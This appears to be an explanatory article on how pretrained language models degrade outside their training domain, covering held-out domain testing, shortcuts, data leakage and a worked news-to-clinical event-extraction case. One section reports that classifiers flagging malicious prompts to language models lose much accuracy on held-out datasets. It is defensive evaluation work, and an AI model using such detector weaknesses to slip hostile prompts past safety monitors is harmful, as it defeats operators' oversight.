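# Out-of-domain degradation of pretrained language models, and what held-out domain tests reveal

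## Domains, test sets and scores

Out-of-domain degradation is the drop in a language model's accuracy when it is tested on a different kind of text from its labelled training examples. This old problem in natural language processing matters to anyone who chooses a model by its published score, because that score usually comes from the same kind of text as those examples. In *Adapting Event Extractors to Medical Data* (Naik, Lehman and Rosé, 2020), a model's score fell from 83.2 to 67.6 on a 100-point scale when it was moved from news to clinical notes.

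### How a model learns a task

Modern language models start with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict missing words in a very large body of text. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, use the proverb about the early bird as an example. The words "early" and "worm" are hidden, and the network has to recover both from the words around them. BERT, which is used in many experiments on domain transfer, learned this way. The large models behind today's chatbots instead learn to predict the next word from the words before it. In both cases the correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it.

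Fine-tuning and prompting are two ways to apply a pretrained network to a particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples, such as travel comments labelled positive, negative or neutral. This changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Prompting does not change the weights. The user describes the task in the input, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the model completes the text with an answer.

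### The usual test

A fair score requires testing a model on examples it has not seen. According to Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, researchers for decades typically divided one pool of labelled examples at random into a training set and a test set. This random split relies on the assumption that both sets come from the same population.

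The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that such a test estimates the population error, which is the probability that the finished model gives the wrong label for an example drawn from the population of texts and labels. The tester can't observe this error directly and instead measures the share of mistakes on n fresh examples. That share is an unbiased estimate, with a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n). That limit is one percentage point for 2,500 examples and half a point for 10,000.

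All of this holds for P. If a hospital's notes come from a different population Q, a larger test set from P only makes the estimate for P more precise. The margin of error reported with a score covers random sampling variation within one population, and the score can fall by far more than that margin when the model is tested on another.

### Marking words in text

Much of the evidence on domain transfer comes from tasks in which a model marks words. In named entity recognition it marks the names of people, places and organisations. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, a competition built on news text, give this example:

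> **U.N.** (organisation) official **Ekeus** (person) heads for **Baghdad** (location).

The English training articles are Reuters stories from late August 1996, and the test articles are Reuters stories from December 1996. Splitting by date is slightly stricter than splitting at random, but a single news agency wrote both sets within a few months.

In event extraction the model marks event triggers, the words that refer to something happening or holding true. A hospital discharge summary quoted in *Knowledge-rich temporal relation identification and classification in clinical notes* contains two of them:

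> She has not **complained** of any **fever**.

Annotators mark the events a text mentions and record separately whether the text denies them, so "fever" counts as an event in "The patient had no fever." In *Towards Open Domain Event Trigger Identification using Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Naik and Rosé (2020) treat trigger identification as a yes-or-no decision about every word, which makes it easy to count a model's correct and incorrect predictions.

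### Five measures from one table

Suppose that a model reads 1,000 words of a clinical note, of which 160 are event triggers, and marks 120 words.

| | Model marks the word | Model leaves the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word is a trigger | 96 | 64 | 160 |
| Word is not a trigger | 24 | 816 | 840 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the words the model marks as triggers that are triggers. Recall is the share of the true triggers that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. Prevalence is the share of all words that are triggers, so it depends only on the text. The false-positive rate is the share of non-triggers that the model marks as triggers.

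| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 96 / 120 | 80% |
| Recall | 96 / 160 | 60% |
| F1 | 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) | 68.6% |
| Prevalence | 160 / 1,000 | 16% |
| False-positive rate | 24 / 840 | 2.9% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would be 91.2% here. That overstates the model's skill, since a program that marked nothing would reach 84%. Researchers therefore report F1 on such tasks, but its weakness is that it treats a missed trigger and a false alarm as equally bad. The general formula, which Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder print, includes a weight β that favours recall when it is above 1, and F1 sets β to 1. A clinic that fears missed diagnoses more than false alarms might well choose a higher value.

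Scoring is stricter for names because a name can span several words. The CoNLL-2003 competition counted an entity as correct only if it matched the annotators' version exactly, so a system that marked "U.N. official" as the organisation would add a false positive and still miss "U.N.". Under this rule, the best of the sixteen competing systems reached an F1 of 88.76 on the English test articles.

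### What a domain is

Formally, a domain is a joint distribution P(X, Y) over texts X and labels Y, which specifies how often each text occurs and how often each label goes with it. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition. The labelled training data come from the source domain, and the model is then applied to the target domain. For a prompted model, the source is the domain of the solved examples in the prompt; a prompt without examples has no source domain in this sense. The in-domain score is the model's performance on unseen examples from the source domain.

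Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, define a domain more narrowly, as the texts and their distribution P(X), and treat the labels as part of the task. The wider definition is better for deployment decisions, because a change in the labels can degrade a model's output as much as a change in vocabulary.

Everyday usage is looser than either. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (Plank, 2016) calls "domain" an overloaded term that researchers mostly use for a body of text with a common topic or genre, although texts also differ in style, medium and the writer's background. The Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences, has long been the standard example of newswire, but Ramponi and Plank point out that it also includes reviews and some prose. They also ask whether Twitter is one domain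 or several, and leave the question open.

*Can Humans Identify Domains?* (Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can recognise domains. Twelve annotators sorted English sentences into eleven genres, with three people judging each sentence. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for passages of five. For ten broad topics, it was about 0.52 in both cases. All three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from a work of fiction. The majority vote matched the recorded genre for 81% of the passages, so people can largely recover genre given enough context. But some genres are hard to tell apart, particularly academic writing, biography and textbooks. A name such as "news" or "clinical notes" is therefore a weak guide to P(X, Y), and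 the documents themselves are a better basis for planning a test.

### Three ways a domain can change

The joint distribution of texts and labels, P(X, Y), equals P(X) times P(Y | X), the probability of a label given the text. It also equals P(Y) times P(X | Y), the probability of a text given its label. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) both classify shifts by which of these factors changes.

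Under covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Surgical notes contain words such as "excision" and "irrigated" that rarely appear in newspapers, but an annotator following the same rules would mark them as events in either domain. A model that had learned P(Y | X) correctly for every possible text would lose nothing from this shift. Real models learn it only from texts in the source domain, so they have to extrapolate to other texts.

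Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, P(Y), while the texts that go with each label look the same as before. In the test sets that Naik and colleagues used, event triggers made up 10.9% of the words in news, 16.5% in clinical notes and 9.2% in conversations between doctors and patients. Suppose the model in the table above moves to text where only 90 words in 1,000 are triggers, and its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. It finds 54 triggers and raises 26 false alarms, so its precision drops from 80% to 67.5%. Precision drops because there are fewer triggers to find and more words that can cause a false alarm.

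Concept shift changes what the labels mean, so the same text calls for a different answer. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Annotation rules can have the same effect. Naik and colleagues mark the long-term state in "The patient has a long history of COPD" (a chronic lung disease) as an event in their medical data, whereas the guidelines for the news data generally leave such states unmarked. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* describes the extreme case for tasks with two labels, in which the target reverses the label probabilities and the two tasks contradict each other. A model given only the text cannot then be right in both domains. It also needs an indication of the domain, such as a product category placed before the review.

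Researchers use these names inconsistently. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(Y | X), which the survey and the thesis call concept shift, so it is safer to check which factor changes than to rely on the term.

Moving between real domains usually changes more than one factor. Clinical notes differ from news in vocabulary and event density. Part of the difference in density arises because the medical annotation guidelines include kinds of events that the news guidelines leave out. Unlabelled documents from the target domain are enough to show that P(X) has changed, but finding out whether P(Y | X) has also changed requires labelling some of them or at least comparing the two sets of guidelines.

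The gap between the two populations can be very wide. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that was tested on ten domains absent from its training data. Of 5,000 texts by human writers, the detector gave 3,019 a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written, which is a false-positive rate of at least 60%. A good in-domain score gives little warning of such errors on unfamiliar documents.

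## Holding out a whole domain instead of a random sample

A random split doesn't reveal whether a model will do badly on documents from unfamiliar sources, because it puts documents from every source into both the training set and the test set. Suppose a researcher collects articles from a hundred news sites, labels each one reliable or unreliable, and splits the pool at random. Each site's house style, layout and usual topics then appear on both sides of the split. If most articles from a site carry the same label, a model can do well by recognising the site, so a high score doesn't show that it can judge reliability. If the researcher instead keeps every article from some sites out of training and tests the model on those, recognising a familiar site no longer helps, and the score depends on what carries over to new sites.

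In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) divides each document into c, the content that bears on the label, and s, the signature of its publisher. When the two classes come from different publishers, the mutual information I(s; y), which measures how much knowing s reduces uncertainty about the label y, is much higher in the collection than it will be in use. Training only reduces errors on the collection, so it does not favor c over s. More documents from the same publishers do not help, because they contain the same association. A cue like s, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut.

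An experiment with shuffled labels shows how much a shortcut can raise accuracy on a random split. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on equal numbers of articles from reliable and unreliable sites. The model reached 96.9% accuracy on a random split. They then shuffled the labels among the sites, so that a site's label was unrelated to its reliability, and trained again. Accuracy was still 95.0%, which the model could only have achieved by recognising sites.

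With the true labels and whole sites held out, accuracy averaged 80.4% over five divisions of the sites, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The model had therefore learned something that carried over to the held-out sites. But a model that had learned nothing about reliability would have scored almost as high on the random split.

### Classifiers that flag malicious prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the same comparison to classifiers that flag malicious prompts, which are inputs meant to make a language model do something its operator forbids. The benchmark combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and recorded the activations of its last layer, which are the numbers that layer computes. Fomin then trained a logistic regression on these activations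 to separate malicious from benign prompts.

Fomin measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, also written AUROC). It equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

Five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, gave an AUC of 0.996. The official test sets that come with six of the datasets gave 0.997. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and scored the one left out, and the AUC fell to 0.912. The classifier ranked about 4 in 1,000 pairs of malicious and benign prompts the wrong way round in cross-validation, compared with about 88 in 1,000 when whole datasets were held out.

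The 0.912 pools the predictions of 17 separately trained classifiers (Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets). Their scores need not be on the same scale, so some of the fall may come from that mismatch. Accuracy on each dataset avoids the problem:

| Dataset | Gap in points | Accuracy with dataset held out | Accuracy on usual test set | Prompts in usual test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 25.4 | 69.1% | 94.5% | 10,000 |
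| mosscap | 20.1 | 79.4% | 99.5% | 27,728 |
| qualifire | 18.0 | 77.8% | 95.8% | 5,000 |
| enron | 16.6 | 82.6% | 99.2% | 4,000 |
| deepset | 2.5 | 77.7% | 80.2% | 116 |
| safeguard | 1.2 | 96.7% | 97.9% | 2,060 |

The usual score does not predict the size of the gap. The safeguard and qualifire datasets look equally easy on their usual test sets, but the gap is about one point for one and 18 points for the other. The deepset gap could be chance, because a score from 116 prompts has a standard error of about 3.7 points.

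Across four language models from three families, the gap in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. For this comparison, Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on held-out datasets, which favours the held-out score, so the true gaps are probably at least as large. Results on individual datasets also varied by model. On one dataset, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of the malicious prompts, while the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest model, caught none.

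The classifier could have used dataset identity, because that information was available in the activations. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was 96.6% accurate, compared with 5.6% for guessing, when given the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. With the raw activations used for the 0.912 result, it was 89.1% accurate.

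It is harder to establish whether the malicious-prompt classifier relied on that information. Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when each dataset in turn was left out of training. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign when at least one dataset was left out. Removing all 14 lowered the average AUC only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

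Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Dataset identity and maliciousness therefore seem to share some directions, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other.

The gap also appears on datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts. This matters because six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. Any feature that identifies one of these 11 datasets also gives away the label, which could make shortcuts unusually easy to learn. Fomin recomputed the gap on five of the six mixed datasets and found an average of 12.5 points, weighted by size, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. Fomin left out the sixth, which is 95% malicious, and including it makes the gap larger. The 12.5 points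 appear to be a difference in accuracy, so they are not comparable with the 8.4 points of AUC. If the single-class datasets stayed in the training pool, they may still have encouraged the classifier to learn shortcuts.

### Detectors of machine-written text

The detector from the end of the previous section, which labelled most human writing as machine-written, was also tested on a held-out domain. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* used MAGE, a collection of human and machine writing from ten domains, including Yelp reviews and news. The paper fine-tuned RoBERTa on nine domains, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each domain had been held out once. The same 27 language models supplied the machine-written text throughout, so only the domain changed.

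They reported AUC and the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of machine texts the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of human texts. The detection rate would matter more to a university checking essays, since AUC averages over every threshold, including many that would accuse a large share of innocent students.

On MAGE's ordinary test set, which covers domains seen in training, AUC was 0.982 and the detection rate was 80.1%. Holding out each domain in turn lowered the average AUC by 0.048, to 0.934, and the average detection rate by 21 points, to 58.8%. Detection was lowest on the news collection XSum, at 27.4%, and highest on the debate forum Change My View, at 86.6%.

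These detection rates are rough because there were only 500 human texts per domain, so the 1% threshold depends on the five that look most machine-like. The researchers also trained only once per domain. They set each threshold using labelled texts from the target domain, which someone deploying the detector may not have.

They then trained on one benchmark and tested on another, which changes both the kind of writing and the language models that produced the machine text. Each cell below gives AUC, then the detection rate at 1% false positives:

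| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs (peer reviews) | Tested on MAGE (ten domains) | Tested on FAID (academic writing) | Tested on MIRAGE (five domains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000, 99.9% | 0.533, 3.4% | 0.785, 34.0% | 0.752, 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931, 52.9% | 0.982, 80.1% | 0.718, 3.8% | 0.787, 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949, 83.2% | 0.551, 3.5% | 0.997, 92.4% | 0.828, 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995, 89.1% | 0.605, 11.9% | 0.920, 4.2% | 0.976, 78.4% |

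The detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Transfer also depends on direction. The detection rate was 89.1% when training on MIRAGE and testing on peer reviews, but 26.2% in the reverse direction.

In one case, the detector trained on MAGE did better on new data than on its own test set. It caught 89.6% of machine texts in HC3, an early collection of ChatGPT answers, compared with 80.1% in the MAGE test set. HC3 may be easier. A held-out domain score depends on the difficulty of the target as well as on what the model learned, and unfamiliar names and words can lower it even when the model has learned no shortcut.

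### Where to draw the boundary

The test data should differ from the training data in the same way that the data in actual use will. A hospital buying a model trained on other hospitals' notes needs a score measured on notes from a hospital that supplied no training data. A publisher that will run a model on next year's articles needs a split by date, and a company moving a classifier from product reviews to support emails needs a split by genre.

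Some researchers build several splits from one collection. The misinformation benchmark in *Yesterday's News* (2024) has a random split and others that hold out publishers, political leanings or types of misinformation. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) trains a propaganda classifier on left-leaning mainstream sources and tests it on right-leaning ones, and uses a similar split by credibility.

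If the domain boundary is in the wrong place, the held-out score stays misleadingly close to the in-domain score. Verma found this in a popular fake-news collection whose genuine articles all come from Reuters. A simple word-based classifier had an average precision (a summary of precision over all thresholds) of 0.9995 under a random split, 0.9964 when the test articles were later than the training articles, and 0.9475 when they covered different topics. Fake articles made up about 11% and 12% of the last two test sets, so that share does not explain the difference between their scores. The publishers' styles had hardly changed over the period, so splitting by date left the style shortcut intact. Zhou and colleagues likewise saw no clear decline when they tested models trained on 2018 news on each month of 2019.

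The split by topic was not strict enough either. The genuine articles came from Reuters in both the training and test sets, so agency style still predicted the label. When Verma tested three models on LIAR, an independent collection of fact-checked political statements, AUC dropped to between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance. The missing shortcut does not explain the whole drop, because LIAR statements average 18 words and the news articles about 415. Still, holding out a domain removes only the cues that it does not share with the training domains.

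Leaving a related dataset in training also makes the score too high. Fomin had two datasets of harmful requests. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when one was held out and the other stayed in training, but 44.6% when both were held out. Someone who expects a new type of input should therefore hold out the whole type.

One held-out domain is also a small sample of the domains a model might be used on. Among the five divisions of sites that Zhou and colleagues tried, the best gave over 90% accuracy and the worst under 60%. The usual remedy is leave-one-domain-out testing, in which each domain is held out once. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), a study of how language models pick software tools, tests 49 domains this way, with three training runs each, and weights them equally in the average so that large domains do not dominate. The average can still hide a failure, so the worst score and the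 scores of the most similar domains are useful to anyone with a particular domain in mind.

### Keeping sources and copies on one side

Once the boundary is chosen, every document from a source has to stay on the same side of it, whether that source is a patient, an author, a website or an institution. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* kept all reviews of the same paper together when dividing the peer-review data into training and validation sets. Fomin merged two datasets into a single source because both put the same instructions in front of every prompt.

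When a source appears in both the training and held-out data, the held-out score rises towards the random-split score. Researchers can check for this overlap with the shuffled-label experiment, in which they give each source an arbitrary label, retrain the model, and test it on the held-out sources. The model should do no better than chance on average, and a clearly higher score suggests that it can still recognise sources across the split.

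Duplicates are a separate problem, because the same text can appear under several sources. In the fake-news collection, 19.4% of the test documents in a random split also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing duplicates lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9865, since the classifier could already label nearly everything else by style. The effect can be much larger on a harder task. If a model is right on 70% of new documents and on every document it has already seen, its measured accuracy would be about 76% on a test set with 19.4% duplicates.

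Exact matching misses copies with small changes. For one set of transfer tests, *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* removed any training example that shared a run of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a test example. News articles can also repeat the same content without being copies. Zhou and colleagues counted more than 100 articles from over 60 outlets about a single trade agreement within two days. They recommend splitting by both site and date, even though date made little difference in their own tests. Reporting scores separately for test documents with and without a close match in training helps show whether copies are inflating the overall score. A large gap between the two suggests that they are.

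### Choosing the model without the target

After dividing the data, developers still make many choices, such as the learning rate, the decision threshold and the checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved during training). If they choose the options that score best on the target domain, the held-out score is too high, because they have fitted the model to the test. This leak is easy to miss because the target documents were never used in training.

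Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways of choosing a model for image classification. The first uses validation examples pooled from all the source domains. The second holds out each source domain in turn and picks the settings with the best average result. The third, which they call the oracle and reject as a valid benchmark, uses examples from the test domain. For ordinary training, average accuracy was 67.0% with pooled source validation and 68.9% with the oracle.

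The effect was far larger for one method designed to carry over to new domains, which scored 51.8% with source validation and 70.2% with the oracle on Colored MNIST, an artificial set of coloured digits. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites this dataset as a case where most of the reported gains disappear when the test domain is not used for model selection. Such a leak can reverse a comparison between methods. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), one method was 1.03 points behind ordinary training when the checkpoint was chosen using source data, and 2.80 points ahead when it was chosen by target accuracy.

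The leak is often smaller. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured a leak of between 0.07 and 1.26 points in four comparisons on images. The leak shrank by 35% to 79% when the same settings had to be used for three test domains, because settings that suit one domain by luck are less likely to suit all three. These numbers come from images and motion sensors, so they are only a rough guide to the leak's size in text.

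In practice, researchers should make every choice using source data. *From Relevance to Validity* does this for training, calibration, checkpoint selection and early stopping (ending training when the validation score stops improving). It also matters where a study's validation set comes from. *Yesterday's News* takes it from the training data, but the political split in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* takes it from the same right-leaning sources as the test set, so choosing a checkpoint on it would use the target domain.

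There is only weak evidence that holding out source domains during validation works better than pooling them, although it seems closer to the conditions of deployment. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested it on reviews from four product categories, using a criterion that combined average and worst performance on held-out sources. Accuracy on the target was 0.34 points lower than with pooled validation. In a second study, Zaveri designed a new rule on two image datasets and tested it unchanged on two others. The gain was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also got better results from pooled validation, which is a sensible default because it needs only one training run for each setting.

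With either method, the validation score does not predict how well a model will do on a new domain. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which reached an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics. It had a better in-domain score than the simpler classifier but was the worse choice for new topics, where its average precision fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the simpler classifier.

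A held-out domain also becomes a less reliable test once it has been used to choose between methods. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* tried to improve its detector by combining it with a second one adapted on a few labelled target examples. It compared several ways of combining the two on the ten held-out domains and reported the best, which raised detection from 58.8% to 69.0%. On HC3, the same rule raised detection from 89.6% to 92.1%. HC3 left less room for improvement, but we would also expect a smaller gain if part of the first came from selecting the best result. Zaveri avoids this problem by freezing the rule before testing it on fresh datasets. For a deployment decision, this means keeping at least one domain untouched until every choice is final.

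Unlabelled documents can also leak information about the test set into training. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) reports "zero-shot" sentiment scores for methods that adapted to unlabelled target texts from the same pool as the test texts. The paper notes that these scores do not describe performance on unseen data. Someone labelling a fixed archive could accept such a score, because the model will process only that archive. To estimate performance on future documents, the tester should adapt the model on one part of the target pool and score it on another. Even then, the pretraining data may have included the test documents, which splitting the labelled data cannot fix.

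## A worked transfer from news to medical text

Naik and colleagues followed most of these rules in 2020, when they took an event tagger trained on news and tested it on medical text. The tagger uses BERT, which is now several generations old, but the experiment is small enough to follow from the documents to the final score. It is a good model for reporting a transfer, partly because its gaps are easy to see.

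### Documents and labels

The source domain was TimeBank, a collection of 183 English news articles. According to *Transformer-Based Temporal Information Extraction and Application* (2025), TimeBank was the first dataset to use TimeML, a set of rules for marking events and times. Naik and colleagues kept 54 articles as the in-domain test set and used the other 129 for training and validation.

Naik and colleagues built two medical test sets, one of clinical notes and one of conversations between doctors and patients. The notes came from MTSamples, a public website where users post sample notes with the names and dates changed. The conversations were transcripts from Abridge, a company that contracts physicians to record visits with consenting patients. Each set has 45 documents, 15 from each of three specialties: heart and lung medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and cancer and blood disorders.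 Because both sets cover the same specialties, differences between them have more to do with how doctors write and how people talk than with the topic.

| | News | Clinical notes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test documents | 54 | 45 | 45 |
| Words | 18,263 | 28,935 | 76,711 |
| Events | 1,986 | 4,781 | 7,064 |
| Event density (prevalence) | 10.88% | 16.52% | 9.21% |

Sample notes may be tidier than a hospital's own records, so a hospital should not assume that its notes would give the same scores.

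To write the medical guidelines, Naik and colleagues first annotated one document from each domain under TimeML and Thyme-TimeML, a version of TimeML for clinical notes, and looked for cases where the rules did not fit. They then added two categories that TimeML mostly leaves unmarked: long-term states, such as the history of COPD mentioned earlier, and activity patterns, such as "take" in "I take my blood pressure regularly", which describes a habit with no particular date. A tagger trained on TimeBank could not have learned these categories, so they may explain part of the loss. The guidelines otherwise stayed close to the news rules. For example, Thyme-TimeML treats medications as events, but Naik and colleagues chose not to.

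Two experts then independently labelled the same documents. Their agreement on events, measured by Cohen's kappa (which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa), was 0.87 for notes and 0.83 for conversations. Both figures are high, but each comes from a single document. Only one expert labelled each document in the final test sets.

### The result in counts

BERT converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. Naik and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed and trained a small network to predict from those numbers whether each word referred to an event. They trained this network only on labeled news text and used the medical documents only for testing.

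The table gives the published scores, along with approximate counts that follow from them.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Events missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 80.6 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 280 | 410 |
| Clinical notes | 85.7 | 55.9 | 67.6 | 2,110 | 450 |
| Conversations | 75.0 | 63.6 | 68.9 | 2,570 | 1,500 |

In the notes, the tagger found about 2,670 of the 4,781 events (55.9% recall) and missed about 2,110. It marked about 3,120 words in total, of which roughly 450 were false alarms (85.7% precision).

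An average note in the test set has 106 events. The tagger missed 47 of them and wrongly marked 10 other words as events. Someone who checked only the marked words would find most of them correct and might conclude that the tagger worked well, because the output doesn't show which events it missed. Precision was even higher on notes than on news, partly because events are more common in notes.

The source drop (in-domain F1 minus target F1) was 15.6 points for notes and 14.3 for conversations. Only recall fell on the notes, while both precision and recall fell on the conversations. Naik and colleagues did not train a tagger on medical labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a tagger could have done on the same test sets.

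### Comparison with simpler taggers

Naik and colleagues tested two simpler methods that give the score of 67.6 a point of comparison. The first marks every verb as an event and needs no training. The second is trained on the news labels but uses only each word's part of speech, so it cannot distinguish "operated" from "announced". Each cell below gives precision, recall and F1.

| Method | News | Clinical notes | Conversations |
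|---|---|---|---|
| Mark all verbs | 58.8, 66.5, 62.5 | 49.4, 41.4, 45.0 | 44.6, 68.1, 53.9 |
| Parts of speech only | 75.0, 66.3, 70.4 | 74.4, 42.2, 53.8 | 56.9, 64.5, 60.4 |
| BERT tagger | 80.6, 86.0, 83.2 | 85.7, 55.9, 67.6 | 75.0, 63.6, 68.9 |

The BERT tagger beat the parts-of-speech tagger by 12.8 points on news, 13.8 on notes and 8.5 on conversations. So it kept much of the advantage it gained from using the words themselves, even though its own score fell.

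The verb rule has no training data, yet it scored 17.5 points lower on notes than on news. Its recall is the share of events that are verbs, which was about two-thirds in news and conversations but only 41% in notes. Doctors record much of what happens to a patient in nouns and adjectives, such as "fever" or "unresponsive". Errors in identifying verbs may add to the difference, since automatic part-of-speech taggers usually learn from news too. Some of the drop still comes from notes expressing a smaller share of events as verbs, which would affect any method that relies on verbs.

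### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Naik and colleagues then split the medical words by whether they appeared in the training articles. Unseen words made up 52% of events in notes and 20.6% in conversations.

| Test set | Share of events that are unseen words | F1 on seen words | F1 on unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 52% | 73.5 | 61.2 |
| Conversations | 20.6% | 71.3 | 57.9 |

Unfamiliar vocabulary clearly matters, but it can't explain the whole drop. On words it had seen in training, the tagger scored 73.5 on notes, almost 10 points below its overall score on news. The news test set must contain some unseen words, so a comparison limited to familiar words would probably show a larger gap. On conversations, where most events are familiar words, F1 fell by nearly as much as on notes. A vocabulary list would therefore be a poor substitute for a labelled test.

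The tagger did better on unseen words in notes than on unseen words in conversations, although the notes are far more technical. Word endings may be the reason. Of the unseen events that the models identified correctly in notes, 54.8% were past-tense verbs in "-ed", forms in "-ing", or nouns in "-tion" or "-sion". These endings are also common among events in news, so a model that has learned to associate them with events could recognise "irrigated" or "excision" without having seen either word in training. The endings were also more common in notes (35.6%) than in conversations (23.5%). Naik and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis but did not test it, for example by changing the endings. If it is correct, the models would also be weak on medical nouns such as "edema", which can't be recognised as events from their form.

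Naik and colleagues labelled about 500 unseen words from each domain by event type and compared five versions of the tagger on them. Some types were harder to tag than others, and the hard types differed between domains. The best version also varied with the type of event.

### Adapting without medical labels

Labelling medical text is expensive, but unlabelled text is often available. Naik and colleagues tried three ways of using the unlabelled text to make the tagger less dependent on news.

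Adversarial training adds a second classifier, which tries to tell from the tagger's internal representation of a sentence whether the sentence comes from news or from medicine. *Towards Open Domain Event Trigger Identification using Adversarial Domain Adaptation* sets out the procedure, which alternates between two steps. In the first, the domain classifier learns to tell the domains apart. In the second, the tagger trains on labelled news to minimise

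event loss − λ × domain loss

where each loss measures how wrong the corresponding classifier is, and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign rewards the tagger for representations that make the domain hard to guess. If it succeeds, what it learned about events in news should apply more easily to medical sentences. Naik and colleagues tried four values of λ and chose between them by F1 on news validation data, so they used no medical labels here either.

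The researchers first pretrained BERT further, without labels, a step they call domain-adaptive fine-tuning. They combined equal amounts of news and medical text, about 3 million words of each, and continued training BERT on its original task of predicting hidden words. They then trained the tagger on labelled news as before.

Reweighting leaves BERT alone and changes how much each news sentence counts in training. A separate language model, trained only on medical text, calculates the likelihood L of each labelled news sentence. The sentence's weight is then

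N × L / (sum of L over all N training sentences)

so the average weight is 1, and sentences that resemble medical text count for more. One drawback is that L is a product of word probabilities. Every extra word makes it smaller, and the published formula has no correction for length, so it strongly favours short sentences whatever they are about.

The table shows results for all three methods and for Clinical BERT, a ready-made version of BERT further pretrained on clinical notes. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1.

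| Tagger | Clinical notes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 85.7, 55.9, 67.6 | 75.0, 63.6, 68.9 |
| Adversarial training | 83.2, 60.4, 70.0 | 74.5, 62.2, 67.8 |
| Further pretraining | 83.9, 58.6, 69.0 | 72.7, 73.1, 72.9 |
| Reweighting | 86.7, 56.0, 68.1 | 72.8, 67.3, 70.0 |
| Clinical BERT | 85.8, 52.9, 65.4 | 66.5, 65.1, 65.8 |

Adversarial training worked best on the notes, recovering 2.4 of the 15.6 points lost. It found about 215 more events but added about 140 false alarms, and it still missed nearly 1,900 events. Further pretraining worked best on the conversations, recovering 4.0 of the 14.3 points lost. It found about 670 more events and added about 440 false alarms.

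No method was best in both domains. Adversarial training worked best on notes but made the tagger slightly worse on conversations. Its effect also varied in the earlier experiments with news and English literature, where it raised BERT's F1 by 6.9 points in the transfer from literature to news but by only 1.9 points from news to literature. Further pretraining looks like the safer choice for a new domain because it helped on both test sets, although it lowered the tagger's score on news by one or two points.

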